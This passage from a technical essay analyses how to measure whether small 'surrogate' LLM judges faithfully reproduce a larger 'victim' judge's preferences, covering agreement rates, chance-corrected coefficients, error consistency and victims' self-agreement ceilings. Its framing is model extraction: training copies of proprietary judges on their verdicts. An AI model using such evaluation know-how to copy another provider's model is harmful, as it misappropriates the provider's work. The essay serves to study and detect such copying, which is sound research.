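Some baselines in the same study had very low agreement rates. The lowest was 1.9%, between Claude and a Llama surrogate trained with a rival method called LoRD, on Alpaca. Unreadable replies or constant ties could produce such a rate. Reversed preferences could too, in principle, but the surrogate would have to identify Claude's preferences almost perfectly to reverse them so consistently, and no surrogate in the experiment matched Claude on more than 79% of Alpaca pairs.

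Other entries in the table suggest that some surrogates repeated a single verdict. Against DeepSeek V4 Pro on Alpaca, the LoRD surrogates built from Qwen3-1.7B and from Llama both scored exactly 56.17%. On GPT4All they both scored exactly 50.17%. Two different models are unlikely to tie to the hundredth of a point twice. They would do so if both gave the same verdict on every pair, because each rate would then equal the share of pairs on which DeepSeek gave that verdict. If the surrogate with the 1.9% score was also repeating a single verdict, and the verdict was "tie", then 1.9% is simply how often Claude declared one. (A copying error in the table could also produce identical entries.)

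Some of the same Llama surrogate's pairwise replies may have been unreadable. It came within one point of Claude's score on 32.7% of single responses, so it gave readable scores for at least that share, but this doesn't show that it could follow the pairwise format.

Results for Lion, another rival method, are similar. Its surrogates agreed with the four prompted judges on 30% to 54% of pairs, but they matched the reward model, UniRRM, on 77.7% of pairs with Qwen3-1.7B and 68.7% with Llama. The gap may arise because the prompted judges could declare ties, whereas UniRRM picks a preferred response. A surrogate that overused ties or mishandled the three-way format would do badly against the prompted judges and much better against UniRRM. But the victims differ in other ways too, and Sun and colleagues don't report the failure rates or verdict counts needed to test this explanation.

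Some methods may also have been tested on different pairs. Sun and colleagues do not state how many pairs they used, but their rounded results suggest the number. For Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all 16 rates for the main method and random sampling are multiples of 1/900 to four decimal places, as they would be in a test of 300 prompts with three pairs each. Lion's eight rates against the same victims are multiples of 1/2,000 and don't fit 1/900. The researchers therefore probably scored Lion on a different set of pairs, even though all the verdicts came from a common store.

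These low entries raise the average gain that Sun and colleagues report for their method, which is 6.4 points over the strongest baseline across the prompted judges. The two comparisons using Qwen3-1.7B against GPT-5.4 account for over 40% of that gain, because no baseline passed 62.4% on Alpaca or 48.4% on GPT4All. Without those two, the average falls to about 4.2 points. In the experiment with written reasoning, random sampling rose from 42.3% to 87.5% on GPT4All, about one point behind the main method. A surrogate that disagreed with GPT-5.4 about most pairs would be unlikely to improve that much, so the 42.3% probably had more to do with how the surrogate delivered its verdicts than with real disagreement.

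### JudgeLM's 90%

*JudgeLM* made a stronger claim three years earlier, reporting agreement "exceeding 90%" with GPT-4. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of Vicuna, a family of open chatbots, on GPT-4's judgments, which covered 100,000 questions and cost about $4,000. Another 5,000 questions formed the validation set. The answers came mainly from 11 open models of the time, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna.

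The 90% figure belongs to the largest surrogate, trained on all the data:

| Surrogate | 3,500 training examples | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 75.87% | 78.89% | 81.43% | 83.71% |
| 13B | 80.61% | 83.19% | 84.39% | 85.87% |
| 33B | 85.38% | 87.49% | 88.84% | 90.06% |

Agreement rises with both model size and training data, and size has the larger effect over this range. The 33B model with 3,500 examples did better than the 7B model with 100,000.

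Instead of these plain surrogates, Zhu and colleagues recommend a version whose training included measures against position bias and against dependence on reference answers. With no reference answer in the prompt, it agreed with the reference verdicts slightly less often than the plain version at every size: 81.11%, 84.33% and 89.03%. Providing a reference answer raised the 33B model only to 89.32%. The recommended 33B model was more consistent, however, giving the same verdict in both orders on 91.36% of pairs, compared with 87.93% for the plain one.

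The column headings read "w/ GPT-4", but the reference verdicts are the re-annotated ones. GPT-4 gave preliminary judgments, the researchers recorded their own without seeing them, and then they compared the two and refined the labels. They do not report how many labels changed. Changing one label can add or remove at most one match, so if they changed a share $c$ of the labels,

$$|\text{agreement with GPT-4's original verdicts} - \text{reported agreement}| \le c.$$

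Because the researchers changed 5% of the labels, the reported 90.06% agreement could correspond to about 85% to 95% agreement with GPT-4's original verdicts. Agreement with GPT-4 could well be above 90%, since a surrogate trained on its verdicts may have copied some of the mistakes that the researchers corrected.

Zhu and colleagues also report precision, recall and F1, which combines the two. Agreement was 81.11% and F1 was 72.21% for the recommended 7B model, compared with 89.03% and 82.64% for the 33B model. They do not explain how they extended these two-way measures to three verdicts. If they averaged over the verdicts, the lower F1 scores suggest that the surrogates were worse at reproducing a less common verdict, probably the tie.

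### Recent teachers and students

Other work from 2026 also trains cheap judges from expensive ones, but it often measures something other than preference agreement. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 short programs that score responses, then combined the votes of the most accurate ones. The resulting committee averaged 78.11% accuracy against the labels of five preference datasets, which is not a measure of its agreement with Opus 4.6. The strongest LLM judge they tested, GPT-5 with reasoning on, scored 85.72% against the same labels. One of the five datasets is JudgeLM's, whose labels began as GPT-4 judgments, so the average is even harder to treat as fidelity to a single victim.

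*Edu-QuRating* (2026) is closer to a fidelity test. It describes small models that learn an LLM's preferences between educational texts and then predict the LLM's preference probabilities on pairs held back from training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, validation loss (lower is better) fell from 0.307 with 20,000 training pairs to 0.245 with 200,000, and doubling the data to 400,000 pairs lowered it only to 0.244.

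A loss of 0.245 does not convert into an agreement rate, because loss measures how close the two models' probabilities are rather than how often their verdicts match. If the LLM prefers a text with probability 0.52 and the small model with probability 0.48, the probabilities are almost the same but the verdicts are opposite. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.60 are far apart, yet they give the same verdict. The closeness of the probabilities may still be more informative than the agreement rate.

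Judges for search engines usually grade one result at a time. *SAGE* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter student of GPT-o3 that grades the relevance of search results from 0 to 4, at roughly 1/92 of the teacher's cost. The main criterion for success is the student's agreement with human experts, with a target linearly weighted kappa of at least 0.7. This target is stricter than it may look because kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The weighting gives partial credit for near misses, so a 3 against a 4 is penalized less than a 0 against a 4.

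| Study | Teacher | Reference for the test | Result or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | The teacher's stored verdicts | 73.6–90.7% agreement (main method) |
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-4 | The teacher's verdicts, re-annotated by the researchers | 75.9–90.1% agreement (plain models) |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Preference labels from five datasets | 78.1% average accuracy |
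| *Edu-QuRating* | An LLM | The teacher's preference probabilities | Loss of 0.245 with 200,000 pairs |
| *SAGE* | GPT-o3 | Human experts' grades | Target: weighted kappa of at least 0.7 |

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Only the first two rows contain preference agreement rates. JudgeLM's 33B model scored 90.06% and Sun and colleagues' 4B surrogate scored 88.3% on Alpaca, but these rates don't establish which study produced the more faithful surrogate, because the studies differ in the victim, the prompts, the responses and the way the judges gave their verdicts.

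The choice of prompts alone can change the agreement rate by several points. With the same victim, surrogate and training method, agreement with Claude was 76.2% on Alpaca and 81.3% on GPT4All.

The agreement rate also depends on the responses being compared, because some pairs are easy for any competent judge. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the question is how many albums a band would have released if it had made two more. The first answer is "4", which is correct, and the second breaks off after "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". Their surrogate scored them 10 and 1. A test full of such pairs will produce a high agreement rate even for a surrogate that has learned little specific to its victim. Neither study reports how many of its pairs were this lopsided.

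Victims also differ in how often their verdicts depend on the order of the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that swapping the answers changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 11.4% of items from the MT-Bench question set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 3.5%. A surrogate of GPT-5.4 has more order-dependent verdicts to reproduce, so equal agreement rates for the two victims would not mean that the surrogates had done equally well.

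Zhu and colleagues compare figures from different studies when they claim that JudgeLM's agreement "surpasses human-to-human agreement". The human figure, 82%, is the highest agreement between people on MT-Bench. But those people judged different answers to different questions, and their verdicts were not re-annotated as JudgeLM's reference labels were. To support the claim, the researchers would need two people's independent verdicts on JudgeLM's validation pairs.

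Even within one study, comparing agreement rates across victims can mislead. Sun and colleagues' surrogates mostly scored lower against GPT-5.4 than against DeepSeek V4 Pro, but this does not establish that GPT-5.4 is harder to copy. The two victims judged prompt pools of different sizes, and they may have declared ties at different rates or differed in how often they would repeat a verdict. A fairer test would give both victims the same pairs and report each surrogate's agreement alongside the victim's verdict counts and self-agreement.

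## Chance agreement and the agreement of independent judges

Two models can often give the same verdict without either having learned anything from the other. If both choose at random, each answering "first" on half of the pairs, they match 50% of the time, and an agreement rate of 77% is only 27 points better than chance. Chance is also a weak standard, because any competent judge prefers a good answer to a bad one, so a judge with no connection to the victim should still match it on well over half of the pairs. Agreement above chance shows that two models' verdicts are related, but the surrogate has to match the victim more often than unrelated judges do to suggest that it has something in common with this victim in particular.

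### Kappa, pi and AC1

Three common coefficients correct for chance with the same formula:

$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the chance rate and negative for anything lower.

The coefficients differ in how they calculate $p_e$. Let $p_k$ be the share of pairs on which the victim gives verdict $k$, $q_k$ the surrogate's share, $m_k$ the average of the two, and $K$ the number of possible verdicts. Then

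$$p_e = \sum_k p_k q_k \ \text{(Cohen's kappa)}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k m_k^2 \ \text{(Scott's pi)}, \qquad p_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_k m_k(1-m_k) \ \text{(Gwet's AC1)}.$$

Cohen's term is the agreement rate that would result if each model kept its own verdict frequencies but assigned its verdicts to the pairs at random. Scott's term uses the averaged frequencies for both models. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's version allows two raters to differ in how often they use each category, while Scott's assumes that they do not. Scott's term is larger by $\frac{1}{4}\sum_k (p_k - q_k)^2$, so pi is never higher than kappa, and the gap grows as the surrogate's verdict frequencies diverge from the victim's. Penalizing the surrogate for this divergence is reasonable in a test of fidelity, though the penalty is usually tiny.

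Gwet's chance-agreement term, described in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, changes in the opposite direction from the other two. It is largest when the verdicts are evenly spread and shrinks as one verdict becomes dominant.

In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the victim's verdicts split 43/43/14 between "first", "second" and "tie", the surrogate's split 50/50/0, and the two agreed on 77% of pairs. Kappa's chance term is

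$$0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.43 \times 0.50 + 0.14 \times 0 = 0.43,$$

so kappa is $(0.77 - 0.43)/(1 - 0.43) = 0.34/0.57$, or about 0.60. The surrogate has covered 60% of the distance from chance to perfect agreement. Pi comes to 0.59 and AC1 to 0.68. Dropping the victim's ties, which raised raw agreement to 89.5%, raises kappa to 0.79, so correcting for chance does not make the treatment of ties irrelevant.

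Researchers often describe kappa values using Landis and Koch's scale, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the boundaries were arbitrary. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, the scale does not apply to AC1, because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

Sun and colleagues do not report how often their models gave each verdict, so readers cannot calculate kappa from their tables, but they can estimate a rough range for the best result, 87.0% agreement with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek gave one verdict on half of the pairs, and the surrogate gave each verdict as often as DeepSeek did, chance agreement would be between 37.5% and 50%, depending on how the other half divided, and kappa would be between 0.74 and 0.79. Correcting for chance matters more for the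 weakest baselines. If the two LoRD surrogates that scored 56.17% each gave the same verdict on every pair, their kappa was zero.

### When one verdict dominates

Kappa can fall sharply when both models favour the same verdict, even if their rate of agreement stays the same. Suppose they agree on 85% of pairs. If each model answers "first" half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is $0.35/0.50 = 0.70$. If each answers "first" 90% of the time, chance agreement is $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and kappa is $0.03/0.18$, or about 0.17.

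| Victim's verdicts | Surrogate's verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | Pi | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 85% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.82 |
| 90/10 | 100/0 | 90% | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

Medical statisticians call this the kappa paradox. It arises when two doctors agree on nearly every patient but the disease is rare. Gwet regards it as a defect. He argues that chance agreement should never exceed 0.5, yet kappa's chance term can take any value from 0 to 1. AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* gives results for four pairs of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder, with raw agreement between 88% and 100%. Their kappas were 0.565, 0.600, 0.737 and 1.000, and their AC1 values were 0.757, 0.840, 0.820 and 1.000. The second pair therefore ranks below the third by kappa but above it by AC1.

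The low kappa looks more like useful information about the surrogate than a defect. In the second row of the table, the victim answers "second" on 100 of every 1,000 pairs, and the surrogate matches only 25 of those. The surrogate in the third row always answers "first". It has learned nothing about individual pairs, yet it has the highest raw agreement and the highest AC1, and only kappa and pi reveal the failure. Still, a kappa of 0.17 does not mean that the models usually disagree. Someone who plans to use the surrogate on equally lopsided pairs, and cares only about the number of mismatches, also needs the raw agreement rate.

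Randomising the order of the responses balances the label frequencies only if the labels refer to positions. A judge that attends only to content will then choose the first position about half the time, and chance agreement between two such judges, with no ties allowed, is about 50%. Suppose every test pair contains one response from a strong model and one from a weak model, and both judges prefer the strong model's response 90% of the time. If the judges agree on 85% of pairs, kappa is 0.17 when the researcher records which model won, but 0.70 when the same verdicts are recorded by position.

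Both values are valid. Position labels subtract agreement due to a shared lean towards one position, while model labels subtract agreement due to a shared preference for one model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), which compares LLM judges on the winning model, warns that kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when one model wins most comparisons. (It uses Fleiss's kappa and calls this equivalent to Cohen's for two judges, but it reduces to Scott's pi in that case.) Position labels would have hidden the imbalance. If two judges each favour the strong model on an independently random 90% of pairs, they agree on 82% of them, and their kappa is zero with model labels and 0.64 with position labels.

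Randomizing the order of the responses does not address ties either, because a tie favors neither position. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in LLM responses, notes that its eight untrained judges differed widely in how often they declared ties, and that this changed both their raw and their chance-corrected agreement.

### Judges that are right for their own reasons

A shared preference for a stronger model is one case of a wider problem. Two judges that both tend to pick the better response will agree for that reason alone. If one is right with probability $a$ and the other with probability $b$, their errors are independent and ties are not allowed, they agree on a share

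$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of pairs. Two judges that are each right 80% of the time agree on $0.64 + 0.04 = 68\%$. At 90% accuracy the figure is 82%, and at 95% it is 90.5%.

Geirhos and colleagues built this baseline into a measure in 2020, when they compared the mistakes of image classifiers with those of people. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out the formula for this measure, called error consistency:

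$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of items that both models get right or both get wrong. With only two possible verdicts, both being wrong means giving the same verdict, so $c_{\text{obs}}$ is simply preference agreement. (With ties, two judges can be wrong in different ways, and error consistency would count that as a match.)

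If a victim and a surrogate are each 80% accurate and agree on 85% of pairs, their error consistency is $(0.85 - 0.68)/0.32 = 0.53$, compared with a kappa of 0.70 for balanced verdicts. These rates also imply that, in 100 pairs, the surrogate repeats 12.5 of the victim's 20 errors on average. An equally accurate surrogate with independent errors would repeat four.

Independence is a strong assumption, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose two unrelated judges both answer the easy 60% of pairs correctly and guess on the other 40%. Each is 80% accurate overall. They agree on all the easy pairs and half the hard ones, so they agree on 80% of pairs, rather than the 68% expected under independence. Their error consistency is 0.375 solely because they find the same pairs difficult.

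Goel and colleagues extend error consistency to models that report probabilities. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), replaces $c_{\text{obs}}$ with the probability that the two models would match if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities:

$$c_{\text{obs}}^p = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{i} p_1(o_i)\,p_2(o_i),$$

where $D$ is the set of questions and $p_1(o_i)$ and $p_2(o_i)$ are the probabilities that the models give to option $o_i$. The chance term uses the average probability that each model gives to the correct option, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, in place of its accuracy. When every question has two options, it is $\bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)$. With more options, the second part shrinks, because two wrong answers need not be the same. The final formula has the same form as before.

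CAPA is therefore less sensitive than a count of matching verdicts to which side of 50% a probability falls on. If two models give the two options probabilities of 0.49/0.51 and 0.51/0.49, their verdicts are opposite and the count gives an agreement of 0, but CAPA's observed agreement is about 0.50. If the probabilities are 0.99/0.01 and 0.51/0.49, the verdicts match and the count gives 1, but CAPA's observed agreement is about 0.51.

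As a measure of fidelity, though, CAPA has a serious drawback, because it can be zero for a perfect copy. Suppose a victim gives the correct option a probability of 0.7 on every pair, and a surrogate reproduces those probabilities exactly. Observed agreement and chance agreement are then both $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$, so CAPA is zero. This happens because CAPA measures whether two models make the same mistakes more often than their accuracy predicts, and identical models that are equally uncertain on every pair do not. Both CAPA and error consistency also require a correct answer for each pair, which many preference tests lack.

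### Measured agreement between judges

The alternative is to measure the baseline by having judges with no known connection to the victim evaluate the same test pairs. Zhu and colleagues did this in 2023 for their GPT-4 surrogates. GPT-3.5 reached 73.83% agreement with the re-annotated GPT-4 verdicts, Auto-J 74.86% and PandaLM 68.61%. None of the three had trained on the study's data, though that doesn't rule out other exposure to GPT-4's output.

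Compared with GPT-3.5, the recommended 7B surrogate's 81.11% is a gain of about 7 points, and the 33B model's 89.03% is a gain of about 15. Put in the same form as kappa, with GPT-3.5's rate as the baseline, the 33B model scores

$$\frac{0.8903 - 0.7383}{1 - 0.7383} = 0.58,$$

and the 7B model scores 0.28. On this view, the larger surrogate covered twice as much of the distance between an off-the-shelf judge and perfect agreement, which the raw rates do not make obvious.

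More recent judges agree at broadly similar rates. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 19 judges (171 pairs) and found average agreement of 76.7% on overall preferences when each judge read an item once. That figure counts only items on which both judges had a definite preference, so it is not directly comparable with Sun and colleagues' three-verdict rates. An unrelated judge is a fair baseline for the surrogate only if the researcher scores both on the same response pairs and by the same rules.

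Some recent studies report agreement on tasks other than choosing between responses. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), Gemini, Qwen and Kimi judged whether replies to users showing signs of psychosis met safety criteria. Kappa was 0.70 between Gemini and Qwen, 0.58 between Qwen and Kimi, and 0.51 between Gemini and Kimi. Kappa between Gemini and the human consensus was 0.75, higher than between Gemini and either of the other models.

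*AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests how well LLM judges evaluate AI agents' calls to software tools, shows how much the prompt can affect agreement. Judges agreed on 79.1% of verdicts when the prompt included the correct answer and on 92.6% when it did not. *AgentJudgeBench* attributes the higher rate to the prompt compressing the judges' verdicts into a narrower range, not to real consensus. Together with the agreement rates, the average kappas of 0.419 and 0.559 imply that chance agreement rose from roughly 64% to 83%, which partly supports this explanation. But kappa rose too, so compression may not fully explain the higher agreement.

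Other studies report the correlation between judges' errors instead of how often the judges agree. For two equally accurate judges with two possible verdicts, this correlation equals error consistency, so it can be converted into an agreement rate. If both judges are 80% accurate and their errors have correlation $\rho$, they agree on a fraction $0.68 + 0.32\rho$ of pairs.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides the most relevant estimate because its ten judges chose between pairs of responses, using 1,133 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark. The average correlation between their errors was 0.206, and this was not simply a result of model family, prompt style or training seed. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 on a classification task, with a range of 0.161 to 0.603 across pairs of judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 judge configurations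 checked product labels, the average was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The table applies these correlations to a hypothetical pair of judges that are each 80% accurate.

| Source of the correlation | Error correlation | Implied agreement at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 68.0% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, average | 0.206 | 74.6% |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | 0.34 | 78.9% |
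| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, average | 0.391 | 80.5% |
| *SynthAVE*, same family | 0.53 | 85.0% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, highest pair | 0.603 | 87.3% |

The baseline may also be rising. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 language models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group that came from other developers, to keep distillation from distorting the result. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models, beyond what their accuracy predicted. The models answered multiple-choice questions rather than judging responses, but if judges follow the same pattern, a baseline measured with 2023 models will be too low for a 2026 victim.

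Researchers who cannot run their own panel may be able to use published verdicts. AIMS's *Preference Dissection* records the choices of about 32 model judges on 5,239 items and releases the data item by item, which is enough to calculate agreement for nearly 500 pairs of judges.

### The surrogate before training

An unrelated judge may differ from the surrogate in size and ability, so the most direct baseline is the surrogate before it is trained on any of the victim's output. The difference between its agreement rates with the victim before and after training measures the effect of the training.

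Sun and colleagues give no such figure in their tables. Even their simplest baseline, random sampling, trains the small models on the victim's outputs. They report that agreement exceeded 70% when they used only 0.5% of the available examples, so it's possible that much of the agreement existed before training.

Evidence from another task suggests that Sun and colleagues' two surrogates differed greatly as judges before training. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether untrained small models could tell if solutions to problems were correct, with the reference answer in the prompt. Qwen3-1.7B was right 84.1% of the time when answering at once and 86.0% when reasoning first. Llama-3.2-1B was right 43.2% and 65.5% of the time. If the two differed as much on pairwise preferences before training, Llama learned far more from the victims than Qwen did, even though their final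 rates are often only a few points apart.

Format failures complicate this baseline. If an untrained model's unreadable replies, which were frequent for Vicuna-13B, were counted as mismatches, training would appear to raise agreement greatly, even though much of the gain came from learning the output format. A fairer comparison either restricts the untrained model to the allowed verdicts or reports its failure rate separately from its agreement on readable replies.

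### Whether high agreement shows copying

Someone who finds a judge that agrees with a victim on 87% of pairs may suspect that its developer trained it on the victim's verdicts. To assess that suspicion, they need to know how often unrelated judges agree this closely. An average for unrelated judges, such as the 76.7% in *JudgeProfile*, is not enough because agreement varies between pairs of judges. Judges with the highest error correlation in the table would reach 87% if each were 80% accurate. A rate above that of every pair of judges in a large, comparable panel is much stronger evidence that the two models have something in common than a rate above the average.

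High agreement still would not show that one judge copied the other. Their developers may have trained them on the same public preference data, or on the output of the same third model. Suppose two judges each learned from one teacher, and each matches it on 90% of two-verdict pairs, departing from it independently of the other. They agree with each other on $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$ of those pairs, although neither has seen the other's output.

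Shared criteria can lead judges to agree even when they share no data. Most judging prompts ask for similar qualities, such as accuracy and relevance, and judges seem to agree more on narrow qualities than on overall preference. In *JudgeProfile*, agreement rose from 76.7% on overall preferences to 81.0% on 20 specific attributes. *JudgeProfile* selected those attributes because individual judges assessed them consistently and often, without considering agreement between judges. In *AgentJudgeBench*, judges of similar size agreed more than judges of very different sizes, but this pattern disappeared when the prompt supplied the correct answer and gave all the judges the same standard.

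Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct verdicts, since any two competent judges have a reason to agree on a right answer. But unrelated judges also share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. About half of the confusions on those items came from overusing the label "contradiction". Repeating a mistake of this kind is weak evidence of copying, because most other judges make it too. Better evidence comes from agreement with the victim on pairs that it gets wrong and unrelated judges usually get right or, when no correct answer exists, on pairs where its verdict is unusual.

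Even when the researcher trained the surrogate on the victim's verdicts, the same ambiguity applies to what it learned from them. Training on any good judge's verdicts could teach a small model to follow the format and recognise better answers, and both would raise its agreement with the victim. One control is to train the same small model on a different judge's verdicts for the same training pairs. If that model agrees with the victim on 85% of the test pairs and the surrogate agrees on 87%, only two percentage points of the surrogate's agreement come from training on this victim's verdicts rather than the other judge's.

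## The victim's inconsistency and the highest score a surrogate can reach

A surrogate should agree with the victim more often than unrelated judges do, but its agreement also has an upper limit, usually below 100%, because a victim can give different verdicts on the same question. Jagielski and colleagues' definition of fidelity does not account for this, because it treats the victim as a function with exactly one output for each input. If a victim picks the first response in seven runs out of ten, no surrogate can reliably match its next verdict, however well it has learned the victim's behaviour.

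### Why the same prompt can get different verdicts

The most obvious cause of the victim's inconsistency is sampling, which adds randomness at any temperature above zero. If the judge writes its verdict first, the probability of "first" is the probability of the digit for that verdict. If the judge reasons before its verdict, sampling also affects the reasoning. One run may begin with a factual error in the first response and another with its helpful detail, and each line of reasoning may then lead almost inevitably to a different verdict. The probability of "first" is then the total probability of every line of reasoning that ends in that verdict.

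Temperature can have a large effect on a judge's consistency. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) describes a test in which a judge scored 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The standard deviation of a response's five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.

Some variation remains in practice even at temperature 0, which should remove it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $1 + (10^{16} - 10^{16})$ gives 1. Servers process many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The differences are tiny and matter only when two continuations are almost equally probable, but a single changed word early in the reasoning can alter everything after it.

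Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists two more possible causes of inconsistency. Some models send each piece of text through only a few of their sub-networks, and which ones they use may depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers also spread requests across different generations of hardware. Ayyagari could not see inside the service under test and treats all of these as hypotheses.

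Finally, the provider may change the model without changing its name. Unlike the causes above, which make the victim's verdicts vary at any one time, this changes its behaviour from one period to the next.

### Measured self-agreement

Ayyagari's study is the largest recent test at temperature 0. Four judges, all running on Google's cloud platform, compared ten models' answers with a fixed reference answer from an older GPT-4 model. The prompts came from two benchmarks, 500 from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2, which makes 5,000 and 8,050 comparisons. Each judge saw each comparison ten times, always with the reference answer first. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of run pairs with different verdicts, including changes to or from a tie, so subtracting it from 100% gives self-agreement:

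| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.8% | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not completed |

The disagreements were concentrated in a minority of comparisons. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time. Every judge had a disagreement rate between 34% and 40% on its own inconsistent comparisons, so the judges differed mainly in how many comparisons they gave inconsistent verdicts on.

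True self-agreement may be lower than the table shows. A provider can cache a reply and return it when the same prompt is repeated, which looks like perfect consistency. Ayyagari did not prevent caching, and notes that different caching rates could explain part of Haiku's advantage over the Sonnet models.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two smaller OpenAI models on 29 pairs of deliberately close responses, with 50 trials per pair at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on the pair. With ten trials at temperature 0, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining inconsistency to numerical effects in the service, but each trial showed the responses in random order, so position bias may have caused some of it.

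Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report the lowest consistency in *Rating Roulette*. They ran three open-weight judges three times each with sampling on. The judges compared two-part conversations from MT-Bench and could declare ties. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected coefficient, was 0.265 for Llama 3.1, 0.507 for a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and 0.563 for Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the conversations. On the rest, at most one of the three pairs of runs can match, so its self-agreement was at most $0.613 + 0.387/3 = 74.2\%$.

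These studies measure inconsistency in different ways, and the choice has a large effect on the number. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes yet another measure, the share of responses that receive exactly the same score three times running. Suppose a judge picks the first response with probability 0.7 and never declares a tie:

| Measure of inconsistency | Value for this pair |
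|---|---|
| Two runs give different verdicts (Ayyagari's flip rate) | 42% |
| A run departs from the likelier verdict (Yagubyan's flip rate, with many trials) | 30% |
| Three runs are not all the same | 63% |
| Ten runs are not all the same | 97% |

Two runs of these judges disagree at least as often as the departure rate of about 14%, and could disagree as much as 25% of the time, so the judges' self-agreement is between 75% and 87%. Yagubyan treats the departure rate as the disagreement rate when saying that roughly one in seven evaluations would change on a second run.

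A stable average also does not mean that individual verdicts are stable. Gemini's verdicts changed between runs on an eighth of the Arena-Hard comparisons, yet Ayyagari found the same models in its top one, top three and top five in every run. Changes in opposite directions largely cancel in a win rate, as position bias does, but they do not cancel in an agreement rate.

### Self-agreement and the ceiling

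Let $p$ be the probability that the victim picks the first response of a given pair, with the order fixed and no ties allowed. Two independent runs both pick the first response with probability $p^2$ and both pick the second with probability $(1-p)^2$. Self-agreement over the test distribution is the average across pairs:

$$s = \mathbb{E}\big[p^2 + (1-p)^2\big].$$

Now consider a surrogate that always gives the same verdict on this pair. It matches the victim with probability $p$ if it answers "first" and $1-p$ if it answers "second", so its best choice is the victim's likelier verdict. Averaged across pairs, the highest expected agreement is

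$$C = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(p, 1-p)\big].$$

A surrogate cannot improve on this by randomising. If it answers "first" with probability $r$, it matches the victim with probability $rp + (1-r)(1-p)$, which is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, so it never exceeds the larger of them. $C$ is therefore the highest expected agreement any surrogate can reach, although a surrogate may score above it by chance on a particular set of stored verdicts.

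The ceiling is never lower than self-agreement. Writing $q$ for the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, the difference on one pair is

$$q - \big[q^2 + (1-q)^2\big] = (2q-1)(1-q),$$

which is zero when the victim is completely consistent ($q = 1$) or choosing at random ($q = \tfrac12$), and positive in between. The largest gap is 12.5 percentage points, at $q = 0.75$.

Suppose the victim always gives the same verdict on 70% of pairs and has $p = 0.7$ on the other 30%. Then

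$$s = 0.7 + 0.3\,(0.49 + 0.09) = 87.4\%, \qquad C = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 91\%.$$

The table shows the expected number of matches on 100 such pairs for four surrogates.

| Surrogate | Matches on the 70 fixed pairs | Matches on the 30 uncertain pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the victim's probabilities exactly | 70 | 17.4 | 87.4% |
| Always gives the victim's likelier verdict | 70 | 21 | 91% |
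| Gives the likelier verdict, but reverses 4 fixed pairs | 66 | 21 | 87% |
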